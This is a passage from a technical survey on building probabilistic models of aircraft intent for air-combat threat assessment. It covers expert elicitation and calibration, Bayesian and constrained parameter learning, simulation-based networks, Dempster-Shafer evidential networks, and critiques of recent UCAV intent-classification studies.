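The organiser can combine the experts' estimates in a weighted average, with weights that add up to one. If three pilots put the chance that an attacker switches to a tracking radar at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, equal weights give 0.6. The organiser should also record the separate answers, because the average doesn't show that the pilots disagree, which may mean that they have different enemies in mind.

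Cooke's method, also known as the Classical Model, bases the weights on test questions whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. A question might ask at what distance a certain radar first detected a target in a trial. Each expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. Over 20 questions, about two answers should fall outside the expert's ranges, so an expert who misses eight gets a low score for calibration. A separate score for information rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the answer with a range as wide as 1 to 1,000 km. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the two scores combine into each expert's weight, and they describe the method as fairly demanding to carry out. If the three pilots earned weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the pooled probability would be 0.45 instead of 0.6.

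Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared ways of producing a single best estimate. Pooling the experts' full distributions with equal weights improved predictions by 29% over averaging their medians, and pooling them with performance weights improved predictions by 58%. Performance weighting, which Cooke developed, has a less clear record on other measures. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reviews 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one study when it was tested on the same questions used to set the weights. When it was tested on different questions, its answers were less well calibrated than those from equal weighting. It still did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information, because its answers were more precise.

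Good test questions about an adversary's intent are hard to find. Radar trials and exercises provide many questions with known answers, but a pilot who estimates detection ranges well may not be good at judging what a foreign air force intends. With only a few relevant questions, the experts' weights would depend largely on luck, and equal weights would be safer.

### How well calibrated the experts are

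The largest public test of calibration among military and security professionals suggests that they are far too sure of their judgements. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) asked 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partners to estimate the chances that statements about military, political and economic affairs were true. Across the 63,130 judgements collected, statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

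Friedman also scored each person by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.280. The officials knew which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. 96% of them would have scored better by making every answer less certain.

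Errors of this size would seriously distort a probability table. Suppose a pilot says that 90% of attackers and 10% of other aircraft make a certain turn, so the turn favours attack by 9 to 1. If the true rates were 57% and 32%, it would favour attack by only 1.8 to 1. With a prior probability of attack of 0.2, the posterior would be 0.31 instead of 0.69.

Friedman's figures may not apply directly to pilots. The officials were answering a survey quickly, on subjects such as whether NATO's members outspend the rest of the world on defence, and a pilot estimating how fighters behave would probably know the subject better. Friedman also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. The analysts made those forecasts as part of their regular work, so the difference may come from the care they took, which would support using formal elicitation.

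Before they began, some of the officials had about two minutes of training, in which they read about earlier participants' overconfidence. They scored 0.274 on average, clearly better than the others' 0.291 but still worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

The wording of a question can also bias the answer. When Friedman asked half of a group how probable a statement was and the other half how probable its opposite was, the two average probabilities added up to 110% instead of 100%. A panel asked "How likely is it that this aircraft is attacking?" may therefore give too high a figure. Asking the panel to divide 100 aircraft among patrol, reconnaissance, jamming and assault makes them consider the alternatives.

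### Building and reviewing a threat model

Bladon's team at BAE Systems built its 2006 threat model with naval and air force specialists. Their judgement mattered because the model includes subjective variables, whose correct values no instrument can supply. To validate the model, the team proposed that a group of experts review samples around each subjective variable. For a threat level, the experts might see generated cases, each with an aircraft's type, course, emissions and the level the network assigned, and say whether they would have assigned the same level.

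Such a review suits specialists because they judge whole situations instead of isolated probabilities. It can also reveal that two services use "threat" differently. It is less useful for checking exact probabilities, since few people could tell from a case whether its probability should be 0.85 or 0.95. Random samples would also contain few rare combinations, so the organiser should add some.

Engineers at Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation have tried to relieve experts of most of the numerical work. In *Modeling of Expert Knowledge for Maritime Situation Assessment*, Fischer and Beyerer (2013) let maritime specialists draw a network of the situations that interest them, from simple to complex. Software then converts the drawing into a DBN and sets its probabilities. They decided against machine learning because critical situations at sea are rare and change quickly, which is also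 true of air combat. Their example used vessel tracks and gave the results they expected. In an earlier paper, *Defining dynamic bayesian networks for probabilistic situation assessment*, Fischer and Beyerer (2012) tested two networks with automatically set probabilities on VIRAT, a public collection of surveillance video. Setting probabilities automatically saves the experts hours of questions, but the probabilities then depend on the judgement built into the conversion rule, which the experts may never examine.

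In a hybrid method for air operations centres, the headquarters that direct air campaigns, specialists help to build a library of Bayesian networks for different situations before an operation. During the operation, a learning program adjusts the probabilities, and if necessary the arrows, as new observations arrive. The developers applied the method to a scenario in which staff monitor the progress of an air campaign. The model can adapt to situations that the specialists did not foresee, but after enough adjustments its tables may no longer contain the probabilities they approved.

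## Estimating the numbers from small samples and simulations

Observations, when available, can correct the experts' probability tables. Records from exercises and surveillance show how often events occurred, and a learning program turns these counts into probabilities. Air combat rarely provides enough records for this, so researchers have added expert knowledge to small samples or generated large samples with simulators.

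### Why counting is not enough

The simplest estimate of a table entry is the share of recorded cases in which it occurred:

θᵢⱼₖ = Nᵢⱼₖ / Nᵢⱼ

θᵢⱼₖ is the probability that variable i takes its kth value when its parents are in their jth combination of values. Nᵢⱼ is the number of samples with that combination, and Nᵢⱼₖ is the number of those in which variable i takes its kth value. The ratio Nᵢⱼₖ/Nᵢⱼ is the maximum likelihood estimate of θᵢⱼₖ, because no other value makes the recorded data more probable.

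Suppose 12 aircraft on patrol had low relative velocity in nine cases, medium in three and high in none. Maximum likelihood then gives high velocity a probability of zero, and a network using that estimate would rule out patrol for any aircraft with high relative velocity. But if the true rate were 10%, as in the intent network of Li and colleagues, a sample of 12 would contain no such aircraft 28% of the time, so finding none is weak evidence that the true rate is zero. Zeros in a transition model can be worse. If the model gives patrol no chance of changing to another intent, a filter that is certain of patrol can never detect an attack.

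The Bayesian estimate avoids this by adding prior counts, written α:

θᵢⱼₖ = (Nᵢⱼₖ + αᵢⱼₖ) / Σₖ (Nᵢⱼₖ + αᵢⱼₖ)

Harju (2013), in *Automated Construction of Dynamic Bayesian Networks in Simulation Metamodeling*, explains that these counts act like observations made before the data arrived. Harju describes two standard rules: K2 adds one count for every value, while BDeu divides a fixed total, often 1, evenly over the whole table. With a BDeu total of 1, each of the 12 entries in the velocity table (three velocities for each of four intents) gets 1/12. Larger counts can represent expert opinion. If a pilot expects rates of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the designer gives that opinion the same weight as 20 flights, the counts are 14, 4 and 2.

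| Prior counts | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (maximum likelihood) | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1/12 each (BDeu) | 0.741 | 0.252 | 0.007 |
| 1 each (K2) | 0.667 | 0.267 | 0.067 |
| 14, 4 and 2 (the pilot) | 0.719 | 0.219 | 0.063 |

In Li and colleagues' tables, an aircraft on an assault has high relative velocity 40% of the time. With the same 12 flights, high velocity would therefore favour assault over patrol by 6 to 1 under K2 and by about 59 to 1 under BDeu. With 1,200 flights, the two rules would give almost the same answer. With so few flights, the choice of rule matters a great deal, although neither rule is based on any knowledge of aircraft.

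The formula gives the mean of the posterior distribution. Some programs report its peak instead. With one prior count per value, the peak equals the maximum likelihood estimate, so a value that never occurs in the sample again gets a probability of zero.

### Experts' statements as limits

Li and colleagues give three examples, from their intent network, of statements that limit a probability without fixing it:

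- **A range.** At least 60% of the aircraft on jamming missions are jamming aircraft.
- **A near-equality.** An aircraft on patrol is about as likely to be approaching as leaving.
- **An ordering.** A reconnaissance plane is more likely to be at high altitude than at low or medium altitude.

A program can express a near-equality by requiring two probabilities to differ by less than a small tolerance. Orderings can compare entries within one column of a table, across columns or between variables.

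One way to use these statements is to find the most likely tables that satisfy them. Li and colleagues object that the answer often lies on the edge of what the constraints permit, so "A is more likely than B" becomes "A and B are equally likely". An earlier method, qualitative maximum a posteriori estimation (QMAP), instead samples many tables that obey the constraints, averages them and converts the averages into prior counts.

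Li and colleagues' own method starts with the same sampling. If the orderings above were the only constraints on the reconnaissance plane's altitude, evenly spread samples would average about 0.19 for low, 0.19 for medium and 0.61 for high.

The program then derives an interval around each average. To find how far the interval extends on either side, the program takes the gap between the average and the neighbouring probability in order of size, and divides it by the ratio of the two. For high altitude, the gap is 0.42 and the ratio is 3.1, so the interval extends about 0.13 each way, from 0.48 to 0.74. The program removes any part of an interval that would break a constraint.

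Finally, it searches within the intervals for the tables that make the data most probable. The search algorithm imitates how humpback whales hunt. A population of candidate tables moves mostly towards the best one found so far, while random moves and occasional long jumps keep the search from settling too early on a poor answer.

These intervals can be much narrower than the range the experts' statements allow. The two orderings allow any probability above one third for high altitude, but the interval would exclude 0.8, the value Li and colleagues had set as true. Their program learned 0.774, so they presumably gave it further constraints.

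### How much the constraints helped

Li and colleagues measured error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the true probabilities p in a column with the learned ones q:

KL = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

The result is zero when the two match, and it grows quickly when a learned probability is far too small. If the true probabilities of the velocities on patrol are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the K2 estimate above has an error of 0.02 and the BDeu estimate has an error of 0.18. Maximum likelihood has an infinite error because it assigns zero probability to a velocity that does occur.

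The researchers tested five algorithms on standard networks whose correct tables are known. The smallest, Asia, has 8 variables and 18 parameters, and the largest, Andes, has 223 variables and 1,157 parameters. With 40 samples, the average errors over 20 runs were:

| Method | Asia | Andes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 24.27 | 702.29 |
| Prior counts | 2.28 | 226.33 |
| QMAP | 0.62 | 35.68 |
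| Li and colleagues' method | 0.46 | 29.73 |

Maximum likelihood's errors are finite, presumably because the software replaced zeros with tiny numbers, so the size of the errors depends partly on the numbers chosen. The other comparisons are more informative. On the Asia network, prior counts with 200 samples still had an error of 1.08, more than twice that of Li and colleagues' method with 40 samples. QMAP, which also uses constraints, was already close to Li and colleagues' method, so most of the improvement came from using constraints.

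The final error for the intent network was 0.1123. Li and colleagues define their measure as an average per parameter, but a recalculation from their published tables shows that 0.1123 is the total over 36 columns. Larger networks have larger totals, so errors can be compared only between methods on the same network. If the figures for Asia and Andes are also totals, the new method's error per parameter was about 0.026 on both.

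Whether the learned tables are close enough to replace the true ones depends on the observations, as the earlier example of a fighter that turns to attack shows, although Li and colleagues conclude that they can replace them completely. For the fast approach, assessed from equal priors, the learned tables give assault a probability of 0.946, compared with 0.947 from the true ones. For the slow fighter flying away in the first slice, they give 0.206 instead of 0.124. The main cause is the small probability that an aircraft on an assault is leaving, which is 14% in the learned tables and 10% in the true ones. An error of four percentage points matters little for a probability of 0.75, but here it makes the observation 40% more likely under assault.

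### When the experts are wrong

The researchers chose constraints for the intent network that were consistent with the assumed tables used to generate the samples, and they took the constraints for the standard networks from the correct tables. The test therefore measured how well a program recovers an assumed model when everything the experts say is true. It did not include mistaken experts or real adversaries.

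A mistaken constraint could keep an estimate wrong no matter how many missions are recorded. Suppose an adversary has begun fitting jamming equipment to fighters, and jamming aircraft now fly only 300 of 1,000 recorded jamming missions. If the program requires their share to be at least 60%, the estimate can't fall below 0.6. If the experts' opinion were expressed instead as prior counts of 7 for jamming aircraft and 3 for all others, the estimate would be 307/1,010, or 0.30.

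QMAP's results sometimes violate the constraints, which Li and colleagues consider a weakness, but it is one only if the constraints are right. Because QMAP turns expert knowledge into counts, enough data can override that knowledge, which is useful against an adversary who changes tactics. A designer who prefers strict limits could at least check how often the unconstrained estimate falls outside them as data accumulate, and raise any persistent conflict with the experts.

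### Learning from incomplete records

Counting requires complete records. *Target Threat Assessment Based on Dynamic Bayesian Network* handles gaps with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current tables to calculate the probability of each possible value of a missing entry. The maximisation step re-estimates the tables, counting each possible value as a fraction of a case equal to its probability.

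Suppose analysts know the intent behind 20 flights, ten assaults and ten patrols. Nine of the assaults approached, as did five of the patrols, so the estimated approach probabilities are 0.9 for assault and 0.5 for patrol. Another ten aircraft approached, but their intent is unknown. Each of these has a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64, of being an assault, so it counts as 0.64 of an assault and 0.36 of a patrol. The new approach probabilities are (9 + 6.4)/(10 + 6.4) = 0.94 for assault and (5 + 3.6)/(10 + 3.6) = 0.63 for patrol.

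In this simple case a second round changes nothing, but with several incomplete variables the program may need many rounds. No round makes the recorded data less probable, but the process can stop at tables that are better than similar ones without being the best overall. The result can therefore depend on the starting tables, and experts' estimates are a sensible choice for them.

As with missing sensor readings, whether a value is missing must not depend on the value itself. If analysts could explain the patrols more easily than the assaults, most of the ten unexplained flights would be assaults, and the fractions would be wrong.

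Intent is the value most likely to be missing, since adversaries seldom reveal the purpose of a flight. If analysts didn't know the intent of any flight, the program might still sort the flights into two groups, but the data would not show which group was the assaults. Analysts could identify that group if an expert stated that assaulting aircraft approach more often than patrolling ones.

### Learning how intent changes

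A dynamic network also needs a transition model, which a program learns by counting pairs of consecutive slices. Even a long recording can contain little information about it. With a 0.3% chance of change per slice, 1,000 slices of patrol contain about three changes of intent, spread across three possible new intents. Constraints can help here too. For example, an expert might specify that continuing an intent is always more likely than changing it.

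In *A novel DBN-based intention inference algorithm for warship air combat*, Xu, Qiao and colleagues (2020) extended QMAP to time series. QMAP combines expert knowledge with a small number of static samples, and their version, D-QMAP, also uses the order of the samples in time. They tested it only in simulation, on a warship defending itself against aircraft, and report realistic results.

### Networks built from simulated combat

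A simulator can produce thousands of complete records that include what each simulated pilot was trying to do, so intent is not missing from the data.

In *Utilization of Game Theoretic and Bayesian Network Models in Air Combat Simulation*, Poropudas and Virtanen (2008) converted data from the air combat simulator X-Brawler into a dynamic Bayesian network. They wanted a metamodel, a compact summary of the simulator that analysts could use to answer "what if" questions without new runs. An analyst can fix an event at one moment, such as a pilot evading a missile, and see how the probabilities at other moments change.

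*Bayesian Networks, Influence Diagrams, and Games in Simulation Metamodeling* (Poropudas, 2011) describes how the network is built. In the X-Brawler study, the network's state is each simulated pilot's phase of combat. After many runs, an optimisation program chooses which time points to include so that linear interpolation between them closely matches the simulated probabilities. An expert draws the obvious links, and a learning algorithm searches the data for others that are statistically significant. The conditional probability tables are then relative frequencies, the same maximum likelihood estimate as before, but from far more data.

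Harju automated much of this work and allowed each variable its own time points. Harju, Virtanen and Poropudas illustrate this in *Simulation Metamodeling using Dynamic Bayesian Networks with Multiple Time Scales* with a simulated air base of four aircraft. They ran each of four scenarios 2,000 times and kept a quarter of the data for validation. The number of aircraft awaiting a mission changed often and needed 25 time points, while the number under repair needed only seven. The links they added from prior knowledge were sufficient, and the data showed no others.

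An estimated probability near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.013 with 1,500 runs, compared with 0.08 with 40 samples. Columns for rare combinations of parent values are still estimated from fewer cases.

Such a network would need changes before a UCAV could use it to infer intent. Its tables apply to specific times after a simulated engagement starts, but a UCAV that detects an unknown aircraft may have no record of when the engagement began. Poropudas also notes that the network describes only the configurations that analysts have simulated, so it can't predict the effect of a missile that wasn't in any of the runs.

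In the dissertation *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as a Probabilistic Metamodel for Combat Simulations* (US Air Force Institute of Technology, 2014), Kelleher tried to reduce the number of simulation runs needed, since large numbers of runs take time. The method was bootstrapping, which means drawing repeatedly from a smaller set of runs, with replacement, to make a larger dataset. In a case study with the combat simulator SEAS, Kelleher compared networks bootstrapped from samples of 500, 1,100 and 3,000 with a reference network fitted to 10,008 simulated data points. Kelleher concludes that dynamic Bayesian networks are viable metamodels for defence analysis.

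The reference network also came from the simulator, so the comparison measures how well a small sample reproduces a large one. Bootstrapping can't restore an event that the smaller sample missed, so prior counts would still be necessary. For example, an event that happens in one run in 1,000 has a 61% chance of being absent from 500 runs, and therefore from every dataset resampled from them.

### The experts inside the simulator

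Simulated pilots follow rules that people wrote. *The Method and Application of Aircrew Proficiency to High-Fidelity Mission Models* (Emanuel, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works in Brawler, an air combat simulator that the US Department of Defense accepts for analysis. As in X-Brawler, each simulated crew acts on a mental model of the battle, which may be incomplete or wrong. The crew's tactics are a set of states, such as patrolling, intercepting, attacking and defending, with conditions for moving between them.

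The conditions come from tactics manuals and experienced aircrew. A manual may require a crew to do something quickly, and an expert then has to specify how many seconds that means and what happens if the crew is late. In Brawler's own code, these rules can fill hundreds of thousands of lines of nested "if" statements, which few pilots could check. Emanuel and colleagues therefore built a graphical editor that tactical experts could read after an hour's training.

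Analysts have often assumed that simulated crews make no mistakes, or have used random variation in detection range and missile flight to represent human error. Johns Hopkins APL's *Modeling Warfighter Decision-Making* describes the earlier simulations as purely "by the book". A network trained on such runs would underestimate how often pilots fire too early or defend too late, and could misclassify a frightened or confused pilot's manoeuvre as deliberate.

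Emanuel and colleagues replaced the assumption of perfect crews with data from US Navy training. They estimated the probability of a valid action as valid actions divided by attempts, which is the maximum likelihood formula again. With the experts' agreement, they treated a crew's errors as independent and kept the error rate constant throughout a mission. If a crew defends late 20% of the time, the model gives two late defences in a row a probability of 4%. An exhausted or overloaded crew might defend late twice in a row much more often. The study's schedule left no time to investigate more complicated error models.

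Experts also judge the finished simulation. Emanuel and colleagues had them watch replays and look for abnormal behaviour, while Poropudas and Virtanen compared properties of the simulated combat with actual practice. These checks can find programming errors and absurd tactics. But reviewers judge by the practice they know, so they might reject a realistic enemy tactic because it is unfamiliar.

The training data describe American crews, but an intent network needs probabilities for how enemy crews behave. Emanuel and colleagues warn that even the aircraft playing the enemy in training, such as ageing F-5s, no longer resemble the fighters they represent, which makes the results too optimistic. Analysts can put modern enemy aircraft into the simulator, but they still have to assume how the pilots would fly them. If they assume that enemy fighters always turn away after firing, every run will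 contain that turn, and another 10,000 runs will provide no evidence about whether real pilots make it.

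## Tests and comparisons with other methods

The learning tests on simulated samples only checked whether a program could recover tables that its designers had assumed. Tests with people are rarer. BAE Systems ran one in which 14 people with relevant military experience worked through a simulated naval air-defence task. Participants made the decisions with advice from the software, so the trial measured the combined performance of person and software. An officer who distrusts an assessment can look at the radar picture again, which hides some of the software's mistakes, but can also ignore an assessment that is right. A UCAV attacking on its own has no officer to check its assessments, so even a large improvement in the operators' performance would be weak evidence that a network could safely make the decision itself.

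Most other comparisons set one piece of software against another.

### Fuzzy rules

Fighters can fire missiles from 100 km away, and a missile is hard to detect at that distance, so the target may have to infer the launch from the behaviour of the aircraft that fired it. Researchers have tried both DBNs and fuzzy logic to recognise such behaviour.

Fuzzy logic builds rules from memberships like those that Li and colleagues used for altitude. One rule might be that an aircraft has probably fired if it closed quickly and then turned away sharply. If a track fits "closed quickly" to a degree of 0.8 and "turned away sharply" to a degree of 0.6, a common convention is to apply the rule to the smaller degree, 0.6.

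A Bayesian network requires an estimate of how often aircraft make this manoeuvre. If 60% of those that have fired do so, and 10% of the others, the posterior is 0.24 when 5% of the aircraft in the area have fired and 0.86 when half of them have. The fuzzy result is 0.6 in both cases. It measures how well the track fits the description, so it can't replace a probability in an expected-utility calculation. Adding a third sign that fits to a degree of 0.9 would leave the fuzzy result at 0.6, although in a Bayesian network another independent sign of firing would raise the posterior.

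Fuzzy rules do have practical advantages. A pilot can write them without estimating rates that nobody has recorded, and their output changes gradually as the measurements change. Studies comparing fuzzy rules with Bayesian networks in air defence have found strengths in both and recommended combining them. *Modeling air combat situation assessment by using fuzzy dynamic Bayesian network* had already combined the two for UCAVs in 2006.

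### Leaving belief uncommitted

A Bayesian network may give a probability of 0.5 because thousands of observations support that figure, or because nobody knows anything about the question. Dempster-Shafer theory represents these two cases differently. It distributes a total belief of 1 over *sets* of possibilities, instead of only over single ones:

m(∅) = 0 and Σ m(A) = 1

Here m(A) is the mass on set A, ∅ is the empty set, and the sum runs over all the sets. Mass on the set {bomber, airliner} supports "one of these two" without favouring either. Mass on the set of all possibilities is uncommitted.

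Each hypothesis then has a *belief*, the total mass on sets contained in it, and a *plausibility*, the total mass on sets that overlap it. The gap between them measures ignorance, much like the gap between the two numbers in Pilot's Associate.

Evidential networks suit an expert who can give only a range for a probability. In *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues suppose that when an aircraft doesn't answer a friend-or-foe query, it is non-friendly in 10% to 30% of cases. They assign a mass of 0.1 to "non-friendly", 0.7 to "friendly" and 0.2 to "either". The belief that the aircraft is non-friendly is then 0.1, and the plausibility is 0.3. An ordinary probability table would need a single figure, such as 0.2.

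Dempster's rule combines two independent pieces of evidence by multiplying their masses:

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C) / (1 − K)

The sum is over all pairs of sets B and C whose intersection is A. K is the sum of the mass products for pairs that have no elements in common, and dividing by 1 − K rescales the remaining masses so that they add up to 1.

The rule can give strange results with evidence of this kind. Benavoli and colleagues assume the same range, 10% to 30%, for an aircraft that isn't following a flight plan. If an aircraft neither answers the query nor follows a plan, combining the two pieces of evidence gives:

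| Evidence | Belief in "non-friendly" | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| No answer and no flight plan | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Two suspicious signs made the aircraft look friendlier than one did because each range already reflects the fact that most aircraft are friendly, and combining the ranges counts that fact twice. Bayes' rule counts it once, in a separate prior. If 10% of aircraft are non-friendly and each sign alone raises the probability to 20%, the two together raise it to 36%, provided they are independent. Benavoli and colleagues chose their figures only as an illustration, but the same error can occur in any system that combines experts' conclusions instead of likelihoods.

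Strong disagreement between sources causes another problem. Suppose a radar classifier gives 0.99 to "fighter", 0.01 to "helicopter" and 0 to "airliner", while a camera gives 0.99 to "airliner", 0.01 to "helicopter" and 0 to "fighter". Dempster's rule then assigns all the belief to "helicopter", because it is the only type with a nonzero value from both sources. Multiplying the same numbers as likelihoods in a Bayesian network would give the same answer. If the zeros were replaced with 0.001, "fighter" and "airliner" would each get about 0.48. Yager's rule, an alternative to Dempster's, moves all the conflicting mass to "unknown", which here receives 99.99% of the belief.

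### A threat score from zero to ten

Benavoli and colleagues built a network with 13 variables for an air-to-air engagement. It scores hostile intent from 0 to 6, with one point each for an evasive manoeuvre, countermeasures such as jamming, a political climate of war, and a non-friendly identity, and two points for a fire-control radar that is switched on. It scores capability from 0 to 4 by adding weapon range to the imminence of an attack. Threat is the sum of intent and capability.

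An evasive manoeuvre raises the score for hostile intent, although a frightened neutral pilot might also evade. The score has no separate values for patrol, reconnaissance, jamming and assault, so it can't show which mission an aircraft is pursuing.

The evidential network's advantage over a Bayesian network is clearest when there is no evidence. The evidential network then leaves all its belief about threat uncommitted. A Bayesian network that added up the same scores, with equal and independent priors for every input, would assign more probability to the middle of the scale, just as the total of several dice is most likely to fall near the middle of its range. It would give a threat of 8 or more a probability of only 0.09.

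But a decision requires probabilities, so Benavoli and colleagues divide the belief mass on each set equally among its members. With no evidence, each of the 11 threat levels gets 1/11, and a threat of 8 or more gets 0.27. The method therefore still uses equal priors, but on the threat scale instead of the inputs. A commander who sees only these probabilities can't tell ignorance from a well-supported forecast, so the display should also show how much belief was uncommitted before the conversion.

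Benavoli and colleagues then fed in nine pieces of invented evidence, one after another. The probabilities became more concentrated, and 8 ended as the most likely threat level. Changing one input at a time gave these probabilities of a threat of 8 or more:

| Input | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-control radar on | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Evasive manoeuvre | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Following a flight plan | 0.28 | 0.37 |

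The radar mattered most, as Benavoli and colleagues expected, because they had given it twice the weight. This is a useful check that the program works, but they did not test the network's accuracy on real or simulated engagements.

This network also doesn't discount old evidence. The software keeps each input until a new report replaces it, so an evasive manoeuvre at the start would still have its full effect at the end. A DBN's transition model would gradually reduce that effect.

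Computation with sets can take a very long time. The 13 variables have 2,661,120 combinations of values, and the number of possible *sets* of combinations is 2 to that power. A direct calculation had not finished after 48 hours. By combining small groups of variables and eliminating those no longer needed, the program produced an answer in three to five seconds, depending on the order of elimination. *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, a report by Hammond from Australia's defence research organisation, describes a prototype for ships, whose crews also have to rank threats in limited time.

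### Eight types of aircraft and three intents

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, published in July 2026 by researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, reports accuracy. The researchers found no public dataset for the task, so they generated 500 tracks for each of eight types: bomber, fighter, air-to-air missile, military helicopter, small unmanned aircraft, airliner, civilian helicopter and small civilian aircraft. Each track lasts 20 seconds, and the program divides it into one-second windows. The researchers used 70% of the tracks for training, 20% for testing and 10% for validation.

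Three learned classifiers estimate the aircraft's type in each window. The best of them, a simple neural network, was right 81% of the time. The program treats the other 19% as uncommitted belief and scales that classifier's probabilities down so that the total stays at 1. It then moves some of the remaining belief to two sets of types that are easy to confuse, {bomber, airliner} and {military helicopter, civilian helicopter}.

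Suppose the neural network gives "bomber" 0.6 and "airliner" 0.3. Scaling by 0.81 turns these into 0.486 and 0.243. The program divides their difference by their sum, which gives one third, and leaves each type only that share of its mass:

| Hypothesis | Mass |
|---|---|
| Bomber | 0.162 |
| Airliner | 0.081 |
| Bomber or airliner | 0.486 |

The largest mass is now on "bomber or airliner", although a bomber was twice as likely as an airliner according to the neural network. For "bomber" alone to have the largest mass at this stage, it would have to be more than about 3.6 times as likely as "airliner".

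After combining the classifiers and the windows, the method identified the type correctly in 88% of cases, compared with 85% for Dempster's rule. However, the study counts "bomber or airliner" as correct for either aircraft. This answer is much safer than wrongly naming one of them, and the number of misclassified bomber windows fell from 475 to 251. But a UCAV needs to distinguish a bomber from an airliner when deciding whether to fire.

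In the generated tracks, bombers, airliners and small civilian aircraft all fly at 75 to 105 m/s, less than half the usual cruising speed of a jet airliner. The classifier therefore can't use speed to tell an airliner from a light aircraft, which would often be easy in reality. Missiles climb at 100 to 200 m/s, and only fighters have an overlapping range of climb rates, so it is unsurprising that the program identified more than 95% of missile tracks correctly from the first second.

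The 93% accuracy for intent is harder to interpret, because the researchers assigned the intent labels by rule:

| Type of aircraft | Attacking manoeuvre | No attacking manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber, fighter or missile | Hostile | Suspicious |
| Military helicopter or small unmanned aircraft | Hostile or suspicious | Non-hostile |
| Civilian aircraft | Suspicious | Non-hostile |

The middle row has two labels in one cell because the published definitions overlap. Under these rules, an airliner can never be labelled hostile, even if a hijacker is flying it, and a fighter can never be labelled non-hostile, even if it is going home. The classifier's inputs are the estimated type and measures of the manoeuvre, so it only has to reconstruct this table.

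A plain decision tree, which assesses each window separately, also reached 93% accuracy. Combining its results over time with Dempster's rule reduced accuracy to 85%, because old evidence outweighed new evidence when the target changed its behaviour. Discarding the old evidence when it conflicted strongly with the new brought accuracy back to 93%. The researchers still prefer their method to the plain tree because it assigns higher confidence to its correct assessments.

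Extra confidence is useful only if it is justified. If two classifiers are both right 93% of the time, but one always assigns its answer a probability of 0.93 and the other always assigns 0.99, the first is perfectly calibrated. The second is overconfident, and its average squared error is slightly higher, at 0.069 compared with 0.065. If the answer were that an assault was under way, and the UCAV needed a probability of at least 0.94 to attack, it would attack only when using the second classifier. The study does not report calibration, so it is unclear which of these cases its method resembles.

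The researchers also added random errors to the test data, measured on the same scale as the inputs. At a noise level of 0.3, accuracy fell to 86% for type and 87% for intent, and at 0.7, to 73% and 75%. The errors were independent for each input, whereas a deceptive jammer could distort several measurements in a consistent way. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't model deception or targets that cooperate, both of which are common in combat.

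### Predicting the next move

Recurrent neural networks process a track one observation at a time and keep an internal memory. In a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, learned gates control how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. After the last observation, a final layer converts the memory into a prediction. To infer intent, designers can train an LSTM on tracks labelled "patrol" or "assault".

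The LSTM in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, from March 2026, has the simpler task of predicting an enemy drone's position and heading at the next time step. Training reduces the average squared difference between the prediction and what the drone did. The next observation supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label intents, which is a large advantage when data are scarce. But two aircraft with different missions may be in the same place a moment later, so a correct prediction doesn't reveal what the enemy is trying to do.

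Fu and Yang's reinforcement learning system then uses the prediction. It has three decision programs trained with different rewards: one for flying to the target area, one for avoiding detection and one for escaping when enemies have locked on. Only the second receives the predicted enemy state, alongside the current positions and velocities. Each program scores every possible action by how much better it is than that program's average action, and the UAV takes the action with the highest score from any of the three. This assumes that the scores are comparable, but a program trained with larger penalties may produce larger scores for that reason alone.

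In the simulation, one unarmed reconnaissance UAV had to reach a target area in a 10 km square with five enemy drones. It flew at 25 m/s and they flew at 15 m/s, so it could outrun them. It could also detect them from 2 km away, before they could detect it at 1.5 km. After 40,000 training episodes, the results were:

| Method | Success | Average exposures |
|---|---|---|
| One reinforcement learning program | 64% | 1.56 |
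| Particle swarm optimisation | 69% | 1.87 |
| Game theory | 77% | 1.41 |
| Three programs, no prediction | 80% | 1.15 |
| Three programs with prediction | 88% | 0.24 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the prediction. Fu and Yang report 50 runs per method, so the difference in success is 44 runs against 40, which could easily be chance. The fall in exposures from 1.15 to 0.24 is much larger and is better evidence that the prediction helped. The table still needs some caution, because success rates of 69% and 77% are impossible when each of 50 runs counts for two percentage points, and because the article describes exposure as a count in one place and as seconds in another.

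The LSTM's predictions were 80.2% accurate, but the article doesn't state how close a prediction had to be to count as correct. It also doesn't compare the LSTM with the simplest predictor, which assumes that the enemy will keep flying straight ahead. That predictor may be hard to improve on over one time step.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The scores of 93% for the evidential method and 80.2% for the LSTM do not show which infers intent better, because the evidential method assigns a label defined by a rule, while the LSTM predicts a position. The Madras researchers note that studies of military intent each use their own simulated data, with different measurements, targets and labels, and share no public benchmark. They therefore compared their method only with baselines on their own data. Neither of the 2026 studies included a Bayesian network among its baselines.

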